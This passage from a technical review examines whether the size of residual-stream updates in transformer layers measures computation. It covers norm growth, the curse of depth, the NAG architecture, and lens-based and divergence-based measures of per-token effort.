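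Other work finds information about difficulty without relying on the norm. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained linear probes on 60 models and predicted human-rated difficulty from hidden states, with a correlation of about 0.88 on American maths competition problems. A linear probe measures how far a state extends in one direction, so two states with the same norm can get very different readings.

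Masoomi, Bazzaz and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning*, avoid the effect of depth by measuring only one layer, three-quarters of the way through each of three Qwen 2.5 models. They counted how many directions are needed to capture most of the variation among a response's states. On 86 maths problems, a random problem from the hardest level had a higher count than a random one from the easiest level 96 per cent of the time in the 7B model. Longer responses have room for more directions, so length could contribute to this result too.

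Masoomi and colleagues also compared ways of predicting whether an answer would be correct. Using the first fifth of each response, a classifier trained on the path of the states at the single layer they used scored 0.90 for the 7B model, where 0.5 is chance. A measure based on the size and angle of the changes between layers scored 0.56. On complete responses, this measure scored 0.76 and the classifier scored 0.91.

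None of these comparisons holds the tokens fixed, but a simple test could. Give a model the lines "a = b + 1, b = c + 1, c = d + 1, d = 4", followed by either "The value of d is" or "The value of a is". The first ending needs only a lookup, and the second needs three additions that can't begin until the model has processed the last line. The experimenter would swap the letters between trials so that each appears equally often in the easy and hard endings, then compare norms at the word "is" separately for each layer, using only trials with similar output entropy. If the norm still rose with the number of additions, the cause could not be depth, vocabulary, response length or output entropy. If the difference disappeared, the larger state norms in thinking text would more likely come from its vocabulary or from output entropy.

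## The case that update size mostly follows from norm growth

The residual stream's norm grows with depth because layers keep adding to the stream. A late layer's update is then a smaller fraction of the stream than an early layer's, even if the two layers do equal work. Sceptics of using update size to measure computation think this accounts for most of the decline in relative update size that Csordás and colleagues measured.

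### Equal updates, shrinking ratios

Suppose a token's embedding has length 1, and every layer adds an update of length 1 at right angles to everything already in the stream. By Pythagoras' theorem, each update adds 1 to the squared length. The stream entering layer l (counting from 1) holds the embedding and l - 1 updates, so

```
‖h(l)‖ = √l
relative size of layer l's update = 1/√l
```

The relative size is 0.5 at layer 4, 0.25 at layer 16 and 0.125 at layer 64. The rotation falls from 27 degrees at layer 4 to 7 degrees at layer 64, although every layer writes the same amount of new material. The relative size falls faster when updates share a direction. If they all pointed the same way as the embedding, the relative size would be 1/l, or 0.016 at layer 64.

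*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) uses the same sum to work out how large a late layer's output must be to overwrite the contents of the stream. The output has to be about as long as the stream itself, so after 64 contributions of length 1, it needs a length of about 8.

Real models follow the formula surprisingly closely. Gahtan and colleagues measured the average relative update size in six models of different depths. They divided by the stream's length after the update, so the last column below omits the embedding to keep the formula at 1/√l.

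| Model | Layers | Measured average | Average of 1/√l |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 12 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 16 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 32 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 40 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 64 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

A formula that uses only the number of layers comes within about 0.08 of every measurement. Some of this agreement must be luck, since real updates are neither equal in length nor at right angles to each other. Still, smaller average updates in a deeper model are roughly what accumulation alone would produce.

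These are averages over whole models, though, and they don't account for the sharp drop halfway through Llama 3.1 70B. Norm growth may explain part of that drop, because the cosine between update and stream turned positive at the same place. If updates are one-fifth as long as the stream, a cosine of -0.2 shortens the stream by 2 per cent at the next layer, and a cosine of 0.2 lengthens it by 6 per cent. If the updates keep their length after the cosine switches from -0.2 to 0.2, their relative size falls from 0.20 to 0.13 within ten layers. That decline is still too gradual to match the sharp drop, and norm growth doesn't explain why the cosine changed sign.

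### Growth of 4.5 per cent a layer

Updates can change in length from layer to layer. If each update is a fixed fraction of the length of the stream it is added to, and at a fixed angle to it, the stream grows by the same percentage at every layer and the updates' relative size stays constant. GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019, comes close to this pattern. Its stream lengthens by about 4.5 per cent a layer between layers 5 and 41, and is nearly five times as long by layer 41 as it was at layer 5.

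The growth rate alone doesn't determine the size of the updates. With r and c as before, growth of 4.5 per cent requires 1 + 2rc + r² to equal 1.045², and many combinations satisfy that:

| Cosine of update to stream | Relative size | Rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 0° |
| 0.5 | 8.5% | 4° |
| 0 | 30% | 17° |
| -0.2 | 56% | 32° |

So the same growth could come from layers that never turn the stream or from layers that each turn it by 32 degrees. In GPT-2 XL, sublayer outputs at right angles to the stream would produce far less growth than observed, so the updates must point partly along the stream, with a relative size between 4.5 and 30 per cent.

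Much of the growth seems to be built into GPT-2 XL's weights. The matrices that determine what attention writes get larger with depth, at about the same rate as attention's outputs. The MLPs' outputs still grow with depth when their inputs are random normalised vectors instead of real states, and in layers 30 to 43 they grow at the same rate as with real states.

Normalisation is a likely reason why training would produce such weights. To delete a vector from the stream, a layer has to write the vector's negative at the right length, but the layer reads only a rescaled copy of the stream, which doesn't show that length. The layer can more easily write new material slightly longer than the old, and the next normalisation then shrinks the old material's share. If the stream grows by 4.5 per cent a layer, it becomes 3.7 times as long over 30 layers, while something written at the start of those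 layers stays the same length.

This account implies that deleting information from the stream is difficult, but it must be possible. Patrawala and colleagues found that adjacent layers partly cancel each other's updates, and in some models the stream's norm shrinks over part of the network. A layer could learn roughly what the norm usually is at its depth and scale a deletion to match.

In GPT-2 XL, the residual stream's norm grows steadily, but late updates do not become small relative to it. This complicates the sceptics' argument, since relative update size shrinks only when later layers' outputs grow proportionally more slowly than the stream.

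### What holds later layers back

A pre-norm layer receives an input of nearly constant length, so it can write a longer output only by using larger weights or larger normalisation gains. Weight decay penalises larger weights, and *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) argues that this is why the outputs of late layers in pre-norm models grow more slowly than the residual stream.

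Developers often exempt gains from weight decay, so gains can grow without being penalized. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* suggests that they produce most of the growth in outputs. But larger gains affect more than output size. In attention, the same gains also scale the inputs to the queries and keys, which determine where each token attends. Doubling the gains would double the values that attention moves but quadruple the attention scores, unless the query and key weights shrank to compensate.

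Larger outputs would also solve the problem only on average. Figliolia and Millidge grouped states that pointed in similar directions and compared their lengths. In their 18-layer model, the 10th percentile was 0.72 times the group average and the 90th percentile was 1.30 times. A layer receives nearly the same input from every state in a group, so it produces nearly the same update for each. An update at right angles that turns a state of average length by 10 degrees would turn a state at the 10th percentile by 14 degrees and one at the 90th by 8. Two tokens can therefore get different relative updates from essentially the same computation, which makes relative size hard to interpret token by token.

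Weight decay also slows the growth of the stream itself. In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models with different strengths of weight decay and found that models with stronger decay had less variance in the stream and better scores for how much their layers contributed. (Variance here is the spread of a state's entries, which equals the state's squared length divided by its width when the entries average zero.) If weight decay shortened the embedding and all updates by the same factor, every ratio would stay the same, so it lowers the late ratios only if it shortens late updates more than early ones. No experiment here separates these two effects, so weight decay is a plausible but unestablished cause of small late updates.

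### The curse of depth

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, blame pre-norm itself. They use "curse of depth" for the finding that the deeper layers of many language models contribute much less than the early ones, though "not nothing". Their argument concerns a sublayer's derivative, which describes how the state after the sublayer responds to a small change in the state before it:

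```
derivative = identity + (response of sublayer to its normalised input)
                        × (response of normalisation to the stream)
```

The identity term is the part of a change in the input that passes straight through. The second term includes the normalisation's response, which is inversely proportional to the stream's length because a nudge of fixed size turns a long vector less than a short one. As the stream lengthens, this term shrinks and the sublayer comes closer to passing its input through unchanged. In Sun and colleagues' plots of these derivatives for Llama 2 7B, the deeper layers look increasingly like the identity.

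They also prove, for random weights and inputs, that the stream's variance grows at least linearly and at most exponentially with depth. If the growth is exponential, the derivative of the whole network stays below a constant however many layers it has. They conclude from this that very deep layers do almost nothing.

That conclusion depends on the exponential case, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. A layer with normalised inputs and bounded weights produces outputs of bounded length. L such layers can lengthen the stream at most in proportion to L, so the variance grows at most as L². Exponential growth requires later layers to produce increasingly long outputs, as in GPT-2 XL. In that case the sublayer's response can grow along with the stream, and the second term needn't vanish.

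The experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. Sun and colleagues trained two models with 130 million parameters on the same data and task, changing only where the models normalised. The late layers rotated the residual stream least in the pre-norm model, while the early layers rotated it least in the post-norm model, which normalises after each addition. Architecture alone can therefore reverse how rotation varies with depth. But the pattern of damage from removing individual layers also reversed, so the architecture had changed what the layers contributed as well as the size of their updates.

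LayerNorm Scaling limits the growth of variance with depth by multiplying the normalised input of layer l by 1/√l. In a 130M model, it cut the final layer's variance from about 175 to about 25 and lowered perplexity from 26.73 to 25.76. In a 1B model, perplexity fell from 17.02 to 15.71. In a 7B model trained on 20 billion tokens, the loss fell from 2.69 to 2.50.

It is less clear that the method works by making late updates relatively larger. In the earlier model with equal updates at right angles, if scaling a layer's input by 1/√l scales its output by the same factor, the stream grows much more slowly. But late updates shrink by an even larger factor, so the relative size at layer 64 falls from 0.125 to about 0.05. Training could change the weights enough to reverse this, and Sun and colleagues report larger angles between neighbouring layers' states after training with their method. However,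 *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that LayerNorm Scaling concentrates computation in earlier layers and does not improve the use of later ones.

*LayerRoPE* (2026) trained models with up to 512 layers and also found that LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers. Ordinary pre-norm models kept improving up to 256 layers, where equal updates would have a relative size of 0.06, and got worse at 512. Additional layers can evidently be useful even when their relative updates are small.

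Muhtar and colleagues found the same at ordinary depths. They trained models with 12, 16, 24 and 32 layers of the same width, then replaced each layer in turn with its best linear approximation. They counted a layer as effective if this raised the loss by more than 10 per cent, and as wasted otherwise. The 12-layer model had no wasted layers and the 32-layer model had 14, but the 32-layer model still had more effective layers (18 against 12) and lower perplexity (13.47 against 13.72).

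"Wasted" is too strong a word for what this test measures. Increasing a loss of 2.60 by 10 per cent raises perplexity from 13.47 to 17.5. If the test used similar text, a layer could count as wasted even though replacing it did many times more harm than removing 20 layers from the design.

### What accumulation does to effective depth

Accumulation also keeps Gahtan and colleagues' effective depth low. To compute it, they fed 10,000 web texts to each model and compared layers with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two layers arrange the same texts and ignores any overall rotation or rescaling. With L for the number of layers and ρ(k) for the average similarity of states k layers apart, they define

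```
D_eff = L / (1 + 2 Σ (1 - k/L) ρ(k)),   k = 1, ..., L - 1
```

This is 1 divided by the average entry in the full table of similarities between layers, including each layer's similarity of 1 to itself.

If every layer adds an equally large but unrelated update, the state after layer j contains all the updates in an earlier state i, and their similarity is i/j. The average over the table is then (L + 1)/2L, and its reciprocal, 2L/(L + 1), is the reference value. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so its reference value is 1.94. It scores 1.47, which means its states have an average similarity of 0.68, compared with 0.52 for unrelated updates.

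Gahtan and colleagues tested several explanations for why nearly all their models fall below the reference. When they recalculated the reference with each model's measured update sizes, all sixteen models fell below it, by 17 to 77 per cent, so unequal update sizes don't account for the gap. When they also included the measured similarity between updates, every model scored higher than predicted. Similarity between updates is therefore enough to explain the shortfall, and real states are more varied than predicted from the sizes and average similarities of their updates.

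A few extremely long states, called massive activations, distort some of the scores. Without correction, Gemma 3 12B is the only model above the reference, by about 17 per cent. When every token's state is set to the same length, all sixteen models are below the reference.

Untrained models are a useful check because they can't have learned to leave late layers idle. Gahtan and colleagues divided effective depth by the number of layers and found that this ratio never differed by more than 0.018 between the trained and untrained versions of nine models. Dividing by the number of layers makes the differences look smaller than they are. In Qwen 3.5 2B, which has 24 layers, training lowered effective depth from about 1.5 to 1.1. In Llama 3.1 8B, training raised it from about 1.1 to 1.5. Untrained networks therefore score as low as trained ones, but whether training raises or lowers the score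 depends on the model.

Gahtan and colleagues also changed accumulation directly by multiplying the stream by a constant before each addition in a 12-layer model trained on Shakespeare. With a constant of 0.75, the average relative update size rose from 0.32 to 0.82 while effective depth stayed the same. Constants of 0.5 and 0.25 raised effective depth, but the model failed to learn anything beyond the frequencies of individual characters. In this small model, larger relative updates did not produce more varied states, which appeared only when so much of the stream was removed that training broke down.

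This is another reason they don't conclude from a low effective depth that layers are wasted. CKA also can't detect the change when a layer rotates all the states together. Within the Qwen 3.5 family, the models with the lowest effective depth per layer had the highest scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, although those models were also larger and often deeper.

### A network that sets the size of its updates

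None of these measurements shows whether small late updates do any harm. A causal test would change their relative size and see whether the model improves. Figliolia and Millidge built a network that comes close to doing this. Their norm-agnostic network, NAG, stores the stream's direction and its length separately, and its layers read and change only the direction. Each attention or MLP sublayer works as follows:

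1. It computes an output from the current direction and subtracts the output's mean.
2. It removes the part of the output that is parallel to the stream.
3. It rescales what is left to the same length as the direction vector.
4. It multiplies the result by α, a learned number for that sublayer, and by m, a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on the current direction.
5. It adds the result to the direction vector, scales the sum back to its fixed length, and records the increase in the separate length.

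With x for the direction vector and u for the rescaled output from step 3, the new direction is

```
x_new = (x + αm·u) / √(1 + α²m²)
```

The update has relative size αm and zero cosine with the stream, and it turns the stream by arctan(αm). None of these values depends on the stream's length. Step 2 prevents the instability that arose in a simpler design, which multiplied each output by the stream's length. Early in training, outputs point largely along the stream, so each layer in that design multiplied the stream's length and the growth compounded.

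The separately stored length still affects NAG's output, because a longer final state makes the model concentrate its probabilities more sharply. In ordinary models, however, Zhang and colleagues found long states where the output was uncertain.

Figliolia and Millidge tried several starting values for α, and the best was 1/√l, the ratio that equal updates at right angles would give. Yet after training, the average of αm was roughly the same at every depth. Late layers could make relatively large updates without larger weights, and training did not settle on relative updates that shrink with depth.

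They compared NAG with ordinary pre-norm networks at five depths. All the models were mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token: 150 million out of 900 million in this case. The deeper models were narrower, which kept those totals fixed, and each model trained on 50 billion tokens. Figliolia and Millidge report these reductions in training loss, shown here with accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation of a passage:

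| Layers | Width | Reduction in loss with NAG | HellaSwag, ordinary | HellaSwag, NAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1,408 | 0.0118 | 50.8% | 51.7% |
| 22 | 1,280 | 0.0189 | 51.3% | 52.6% |
| 28 | 1,120 | 0.0220 | 51.4% | 53.3% |
| 34 | 1,024 | 0.0219 | 51.6% | 53.0% |
| 40 | 928 | 0.0285 | 51.5% | 53.4% |

The benefit more than doubles between 18 and 40 layers, as expected if norm growth makes late layers less effective. The total angle through which the stream turns also grows in proportion to depth in NAG, while in ordinary networks it grows more slowly than depth. Results on the other six benchmarks are mixed, though HellaSwag was the least noisy of the seven at this scale.

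### Skipping layers by angle

Because α and m are available before a layer does its main work, NAG can tell in advance how far the layer will turn the stream. Figliolia and Millidge use this to skip layers for individual tokens. They divide the planned rotation by the largest that the layer could make,

```
score = arctan(αm) / arctan(α)
```

and skip the layer if the score is at or below a threshold. A skipped layer still contributes a learned vector, which is the same for every token before the usual projection and scaling. During training, the thresholds adjust to keep the share of skipped computation near a chosen target.

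The rule scores each layer relative to its own maximum. Suppose two layers would each turn the stream by 5.1 degrees. One has an α of 0.1 and can turn it by at most 5.7 degrees, so it scores 0.90. The other has an α of 0.5 and a maximum of 26.6 degrees, so it scores 0.19. With a threshold of 0.2, only the first layer runs, although their planned updates are equally large.

In the 22-layer model, skipping 40 per cent of the computation with NAG's rule raised its loss by 0.039. An ordinary network with a learned router, a small component that decides which tokens each layer processes, had a loss about 0.088 higher than its own full-depth version, more than twice NAG's increase. Its loss was 0.106 higher than the full NAG model's, but some of that gap existed before any skipping.

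Figliolia and Millidge also used the saved computation to train on more text. For the same total training compute, a model that skipped 20 per cent trained on 60.9 billion tokens instead of 50 billion and reached a loss of 2.3884, against 2.3878 without skipping. In NAG, a small planned update is therefore a good sign that the model doesn't need the full computation. But unlike an ordinary transformer, these models trained with the skipping rule in place, so they could learn to make their small updates dispensable.

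### Were small updates a handicap?

If NAG's gains come from larger late updates, then small late updates had been limiting ordinary models. That would partly support Csordás and colleagues, because late layers would have been contributing less than they could. It would also support the sceptics' explanation, because the limit would come from how the stream accumulates and would not imply that late layers had less to compute.

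The size of the gain suggests a moderate handicap. Reducing loss by 0.0285 lowers perplexity by about 2.8 per cent. Muhtar and colleagues lowered perplexity by only 1.8 per cent when they increased the number of layers from 12 to 32, although the two experiments used different models and data. Still, the gain is much too small to show that half of an ordinary network does nothing.

But NAG changes much more than update size. It removes the parallel part of every update, adds a gate that responds to each token, and replaces the final normalisation with a learned confidence. The gate alone could have a large effect. In ordinary models, many attention layers direct most of their attention to the first token, perhaps because it has to go somewhere even when the layer has nothing useful to add. NAG shows much less of this, and Figliolia and Millidge suggest that the gate lets a layer add almost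 nothing instead. If so, some of the improvement comes from making certain updates smaller.

An independent test by AlxSp, *NAG nanochat d64 checkpoints*, found no benefit from NAG at 64 layers, where it should have helped most. NAG's error was 0.759 bits per byte of text, slightly worse than the ordinary model's 0.750. In an earlier run, in which the gates collapsed, NAG's error was 0.786. These were single runs on about 10 billion tokens with a very narrow stream, so they are weak evidence, but they suggest that the benefit depends on details of the setup.

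Architectural improvements often fail to carry over to other setups. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, retested published changes to the transformer on models with 1.2 billion parameters in a common setup. None of the four changes to the residual connection beat the baseline, and three did significantly worse. They did not test NAG.

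A more selective experiment would keep NAG's other features and vary only the relative size of its updates. One version would fix α at 1/√l, so that the largest possible update shrinks in later layers much as it does under ordinary accumulation. Another would fix α at the average of those values in every layer. If the second version performed better by a margin that grew with the model's depth, small late updates would be a handicap. If the two performed equally well, NAG's advantage would have to come from its gate or its other changes.

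## The case for measuring change in the prediction instead

If norm growth accounts for much of an update's relative size, a better measure of a layer's computation might be how much its update changes the next-token prediction, regardless of the update's length.

A transformer's final step is to normalise the residual stream and take the dot product of the result with each vocabulary token's output vector. Each dot product is that token's logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The margin between two tokens is the difference between their logits, so it equals the dot product of the normalised residual stream with the difference between their output vectors.

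Suppose a model has a width of 4,096, so that its normalised states have a length of 64 (ignoring the learned gains). "Cat" leads "dog" by a margin of 0.5, and their output vectors differ by a vector of length 2. Moving the state by 0.25 directly against that difference closes the gap, because 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. An update only 0.4 per cent as long as the state moves it by 0.256, which is enough to make "dog" the top token. Other updates behave very differently:

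| Direction of update | Relative size | Rotation | Margin afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight against the difference | 0.4% | 0.2° | -0.01 |
| Random | 0.4% | 0.2° | about 0.49 or 0.51 |
| Parallel to the state | 100% | 0° | 0.50 |
| Into directions the output matrix ignores | 100% | 45° | 0.35 |

The update parallel to the state doubles the state's length, but the final normalisation removes that change. Rotation isn't a reliable guide to change in the prediction either, since a 0.2-degree turn changes the top token while a 45-degree turn doesn't.

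Training adjusts the directions of updates to improve predictions, so there is little reason to expect them to be random. Size would matter more if they were, because a random update would typically have to be a quarter as long as the state to close the same gap, or 64 times as long as a well-aimed update.

The change in a prediction can also be measured in several ways, and counting changes of the top token can rank layers differently from measuring KL divergence. If "cat" and "dog" share all the probability, the update that changes the top token lowers "cat" from 62 to 50 per cent, a KL divergence of only 0.03. An update that raised "cat" from 51 to 99 per cent would leave the top token unchanged, but the KL divergence would be 1.57.

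### Neurons that adjust confidence

The entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small work much like the case in the last row of the table. The model's output matrix turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits, but about a dozen of the 768 dimensions have almost no effect on any logit. The neurons lengthen the state along those dimensions.

Stolfo and colleagues tested whether the final normalisation caused the drop in confidence. They fixed each neuron at its average activation and measured the change in loss, first with the normalisation scale allowed to vary and then with it held constant. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results hardly differed. For six entropy neurons, holding the scale constant removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it.

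One of these neurons has a large effect when text repeats itself. The researchers repeated passages of 100 tokens, and GPT-2 Small became very confident on the second pass because it could copy the first. When they stopped the neuron's activation from rising above its first-pass average, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70 per cent. On ordinary web text, the neuron slightly increases the loss when the model is right and prevents very large losses when it is confidently wrong.

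Adding up each neuron's direct contribution to the logits would miss most of this effect, and so would counting changes of the top token. KL divergence between complete predictions, with the normalisation included, would detect it. However, lowering confidence is different from working out an answer. A large change in the prediction shows that an update affected the output, but the update may not have involved difficult computation.

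### Where predictions begin to converge

The logit lens extends this approach to earlier layers. Researchers can compare the lens predictions before and after a layer to measure its immediate effect, or compare each prediction with the final one to measure progress toward it. The two measures can differ. If one layer changes the top token from "cat" to "dog" and the next changes it back, both layers have large immediate effects but together they make no progress.

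Csordás and colleagues compared the lens prediction at each layer of Llama 3.1 70B with the final prediction, using KL divergence and the overlap between their five most likely tokens. By both measures, the lens prediction begins to converge on the final one near the middle of the network, at about the layer where the relative size of updates drops. So the large updates in the first half bring the two predictions only slightly closer, and most of the convergence happens while updates are small.

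Csordás and colleagues take this as further evidence that the second half only refines the output distribution. They consider this a wasteful use of half the layers, because most practical tasks depend only on the few likeliest tokens. But choosing among those few tokens may be the hard part of a problem, and the cat-and-dog example shows how small the deciding update can be. We can see from the lens curves where the prediction changes, but not whether the change is trivial.

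The general pattern was known before these measurements. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, proposed four stages of inference after studying GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models with up to 6.9 billion parameters:

1. Detokenisation: early layers combine nearby tokens into words and names.
2. Feature engineering: the model builds up information about the context, but the logit lens shows very little progress towards the final prediction.
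3. Prediction ensembling: from about halfway, many neurons jointly raise the probabilities of plausible next tokens, and the KL divergence from the final prediction falls.
4. Residual sharpening: in the last layers, neurons that suppress particular tokens outnumber those that promote them.

Neurons that promote tokens are most common about 85 per cent of the way through the network. In some Pythia models, the entropy of the lens prediction rises again in the final layers, so sharpening sometimes makes the prediction less certain. Lad and colleagues describe the boundaries between stages as fuzzy and the stages as averages that individual tokens need not follow.

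They also found that the absolute norm of the MLP outputs grows with depth and peaks in the final layers. So in these models, the largest MLP outputs do occur where the prediction is taking shape. Update size disagrees most with the lens when it is measured relative to the residual stream, because the stream's growing norm tends to lower relative size in late layers.

It is less clear how much information the intermediate predictions add to the final one. Brothers, Tien and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference*, gave GPT-2 XL 330 English idioms with the last word missing and followed the lens prediction through all 48 layers. The typical update brought the prediction closer to the right word at nearly every layer, even when the model eventually got it wrong. They suggest that the rate of convergence reflects the model's uncertainty. But their main result,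 a score of 0.92 for separating right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance), uses only the probability of the top token after the last layer, so it doesn't show that the earlier layers' predictions add anything.

### The lens and the basis problem

The logit lens assumes that an intermediate layer represents its prediction in the same directions as the final layer. If an early layer uses other directions, the lens produces a meaningless prediction even though the information is present. When a later layer rewrites that information in the final layer's directions, the lens prediction changes abruptly, and the later layer seems to have computed something that an earlier layer had already computed.

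The tuned lens corrects for this by learning a translation for each layer:

```
h_translated = (I + A) h + b
```

Here I is the identity matrix, and A and b are a matrix and a vector trained separately for each layer. The model's own normalisation and output matrix then turn the translated state into a prediction. Training minimises the KL divergence between that prediction and the model's final one. If A and b are zero, this is the ordinary logit lens.

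Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained such lenses for eight Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. After the first layer, the trained lens gives the model's eventual top token at between a fifth and a third of positions, while the logit lens does so at about 1 per cent.

They then used the translations to divide each network into phases. For each layer, they found the directions in the stream that the matrix A changes most, and measured how similar these were to the next layer's. The similarity rises, levels off and falls, which gives three phases:

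- In the first, about 20 per cent of the layers on average, the model assembles a set of candidate tokens.
- In the second, about 59 per cent, one candidate gradually pulls ahead. The trained lens's success rate rises to about 56 per cent, but the logit lens remains at 3 to 10 per cent.
- In the third, about 21 per cent, the model rewrites the winner in the directions used by the output matrix. The logit lens's success rate jumps to between 30 and 50 per cent, and the absolute norm of the updates grows by up to ten times.

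Much of the late progress in a logit-lens curve may therefore be translation. In these models, the logit lens would place most of the progress in the last fifth of the network, whereas the trained lens shows steady progress through the long middle phase. The largest absolute updates come in the phase that seems to do the most translating, so absolute size would also overstate how much of the prediction the last layers work out.

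Most of the extra layers in deeper models belong to the middle phase. The share is about nine in ten in the Qwen models and six in ten in OLMo 2. This fits the view that deeper models take more steps of the same kind, but on this account those steps separate competing candidates, which could be valuable.

The exact number of phases is less certain. The procedure searches for one boundary in each half of the network, so it would find three phases in almost any profile with a single broad hump. Lombardo and colleagues also point out that their interpretation is based on correlations and that they did not test it with interventions.

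A trained lens can also overcorrect by learning predictions of its own. "York" often follows "New", and a linear map could learn this from the embedding of "New" alone. Some of the lens's success after one layer may come from such word pairs, with little contribution from the model's computation. Training the same lens on the raw embeddings would show how much. Without that comparison, a correct early prediction shows only that a linear map can extract the information, and the later layers may not use it.

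Both lenses can also miss essential computation, because they measure only the prediction for the next token. In "Michael has a son called John", a layer processing "John" might store the fact that he is Michael's son, which the model needs several sentences later. The next token is probably a full stop or a comma either way, so storing the relation may not change the prediction. The lenses can also miss an intermediate result that a later layer needs, which matters for the multi-hop stories that Curth and colleagues study with the lens.

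### Surprise in the hidden state

Some researchers avoid the layer-by-layer approach and measure effort for each token as a whole. Herrmann, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2025), in *Measuring In-Context Computation Complexity via Hidden State Prediction*, measure how well a model can predict its own future states. Their method, prediction of hidden states (PHi), adds a bottleneck partway through the network:

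1. An encoder turns the state at the current token into a probability distribution over compressed codes.
2. A decoder rebuilds a state from one sampled code and passes it to the remaining layers.
3. A separate predictor, using only the codes for earlier tokens, estimates the distribution for the current one.

The PHi loss is the KL divergence from the encoder's distribution to the predictor's. It is high when the current token leads to a state that the earlier codes didn't predict. Training minimises this loss together with the usual next-token loss, which favours keeping only information that improves the model's predictions. Random text therefore shouldn't score highly just because it is unpredictable.

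The measure tracked the complexity of maths problems and of formal languages that a model had to work out from examples in its input. It also predicted whether the model's reasoning would reach the right answer. But the bottleneck adds noise that can make the model worse, and it requires further training that can be unstable. The results also depend heavily on where the bottleneck is placed and how the losses are weighted.

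### A shallow head against the full model

*Multiple Token Divergence* (Herrmann, Alcaide and colleagues, 2025) replaces the bottleneck with a comparison of two predictions. Some models have a small extra prediction head, often a single transformer block, meant to speed up text generation. The head receives the main model's final state from the previous position and the embedding of the newest token and, like the full model, predicts the next token. Multiple Token Divergence (MTD) is the KL divergence from the full model's prediction to the head's. If the two predictions match, the full model's processing of the newest token probably added little that the head couldn't.

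The head needs to receive the newest token, because otherwise the divergence can be large even when the model has done almost no computation. Suppose a model has learned two kinds of sequence, random tokens and one specific token repeated. Telling them apart takes one bit of information, but it can change the prediction from equal probabilities for every token to certainty about one. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the divergence could reach 15.6 bits. A head that receives the newest token can change its prediction in the same way, so the divergence stays small.

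Herrmann and colleagues tested this on models trained from scratch on five tasks. Only one, working out an unfamiliar formal language from examples, required substantial computation. MTD was clearly higher on that task than on the other four, which included reciting memorised sequences and copying. Among the formal languages, the correlation between MTD and complexity was 0.52 after controlling for next-token loss. The correlation became negative without access to the newest token.

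The results on ordinary maths are much weaker. The test used the built-in head of Xiaomi's MiMo-7B to compare MTD with the five difficulty levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. The correlation was 0.18 for the solutions supplied with the problems. For the model's own solutions it was 0.20 after controlling for loss, so MTD and difficulty shared only about 4 per cent of their variation. The correlation was reliably above zero, but far too weak to judge the difficulty of a single problem.

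Loss fell as the supplied solutions got harder, with a correlation of -0.25. Text for harder problems was therefore easier to predict on average, but it departed further from the shallow head's predictions. This is evidence that MTD measures something other than surprise at the next token.

What MTD measures depends on the head. A head as capable as the full model would give an MTD of zero everywhere, and with a very weak one, MTD would provide little information beyond the ordinary loss. Herrmann and colleagues trained heads of several sizes for Mistral 7B and found similar results, which is reassuring. But they acknowledge that MTD may count simple patterns that exceed the head's capacity. For example, recalling an obscure capital city might take one lookup in the full model's weights and still produce a high score because the head never stored the fact. MTD also gives only one value per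 token, so it can't identify which layers did the computation.

### Deep-thinking tokens

*Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses the logit lens to measure how late each token's prediction approaches its final form. The paper uses Jensen–Shannon divergence, which equals the entropy of the average of two distributions minus the average of their entropies. Unlike the related KL divergence, it is the same in both directions and has a fixed maximum.

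A token's settling depth is the first layer where the divergence from the final prediction falls to 0.5 or below. A token that settles in roughly the last 15 per cent of the network counts as a deep-thinking token, which in a 36-layer model means settling at layer 31 or later. The deep-thinking ratio is the share of such tokens in a response.

The examples look sensible. In one answer from OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, predictions of words such as "and" and "is" often settled in early layers, while predictions of the results after plus and equals signs settled in late layers. The prediction of the answer "13" settled in progressively earlier layers after its first appearance, as we would expect if the model worked it out once and then copied it.

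Settling depth records only the first layer at which a prediction falls below the threshold, so the prediction may not have settled there. If it falls below the threshold at layer 10, moves away at layer 20 and returns at layer 33, its settling depth is 10, even though the model revised it much later. The measure is also subject to the basis problem. If a model selects its answer halfway through but converts it to the form the output matrix reads only near the end, the token counts as deep-thinking because of that conversion. Repeating the analysis with a tuned lens would show how often this happens.

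Norm growth may affect the measure too. The published formula multiplies intermediate states by the output matrix without normalising them first. If the experiments did the same, doubling a state's norm would double its logits and sharpen the prediction, so the norm would influence when a token settles.

Chen and colleagues tested eight model variants on three sets of competition maths problems and one set of graduate-level science questions, with 25 responses to each question. They sorted the responses into five groups by deep-thinking ratio and correlated the ratio with each group's accuracy. The average correlation was 0.69, and it was positive in 30 of 32 combinations of model and benchmark. The average correlation with accuracy was 0.61 for the best confidence measure and -0.59 for response length, meaning that shorter responses were more often right.

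These correlations look stronger than they are. Averaging within groups removes most of the variation between individual responses. With only five points, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and 12 of the 32 values do. If the groups mix responses to different questions, the pattern could also arise because easy questions have both short, correct answers and high ratios.

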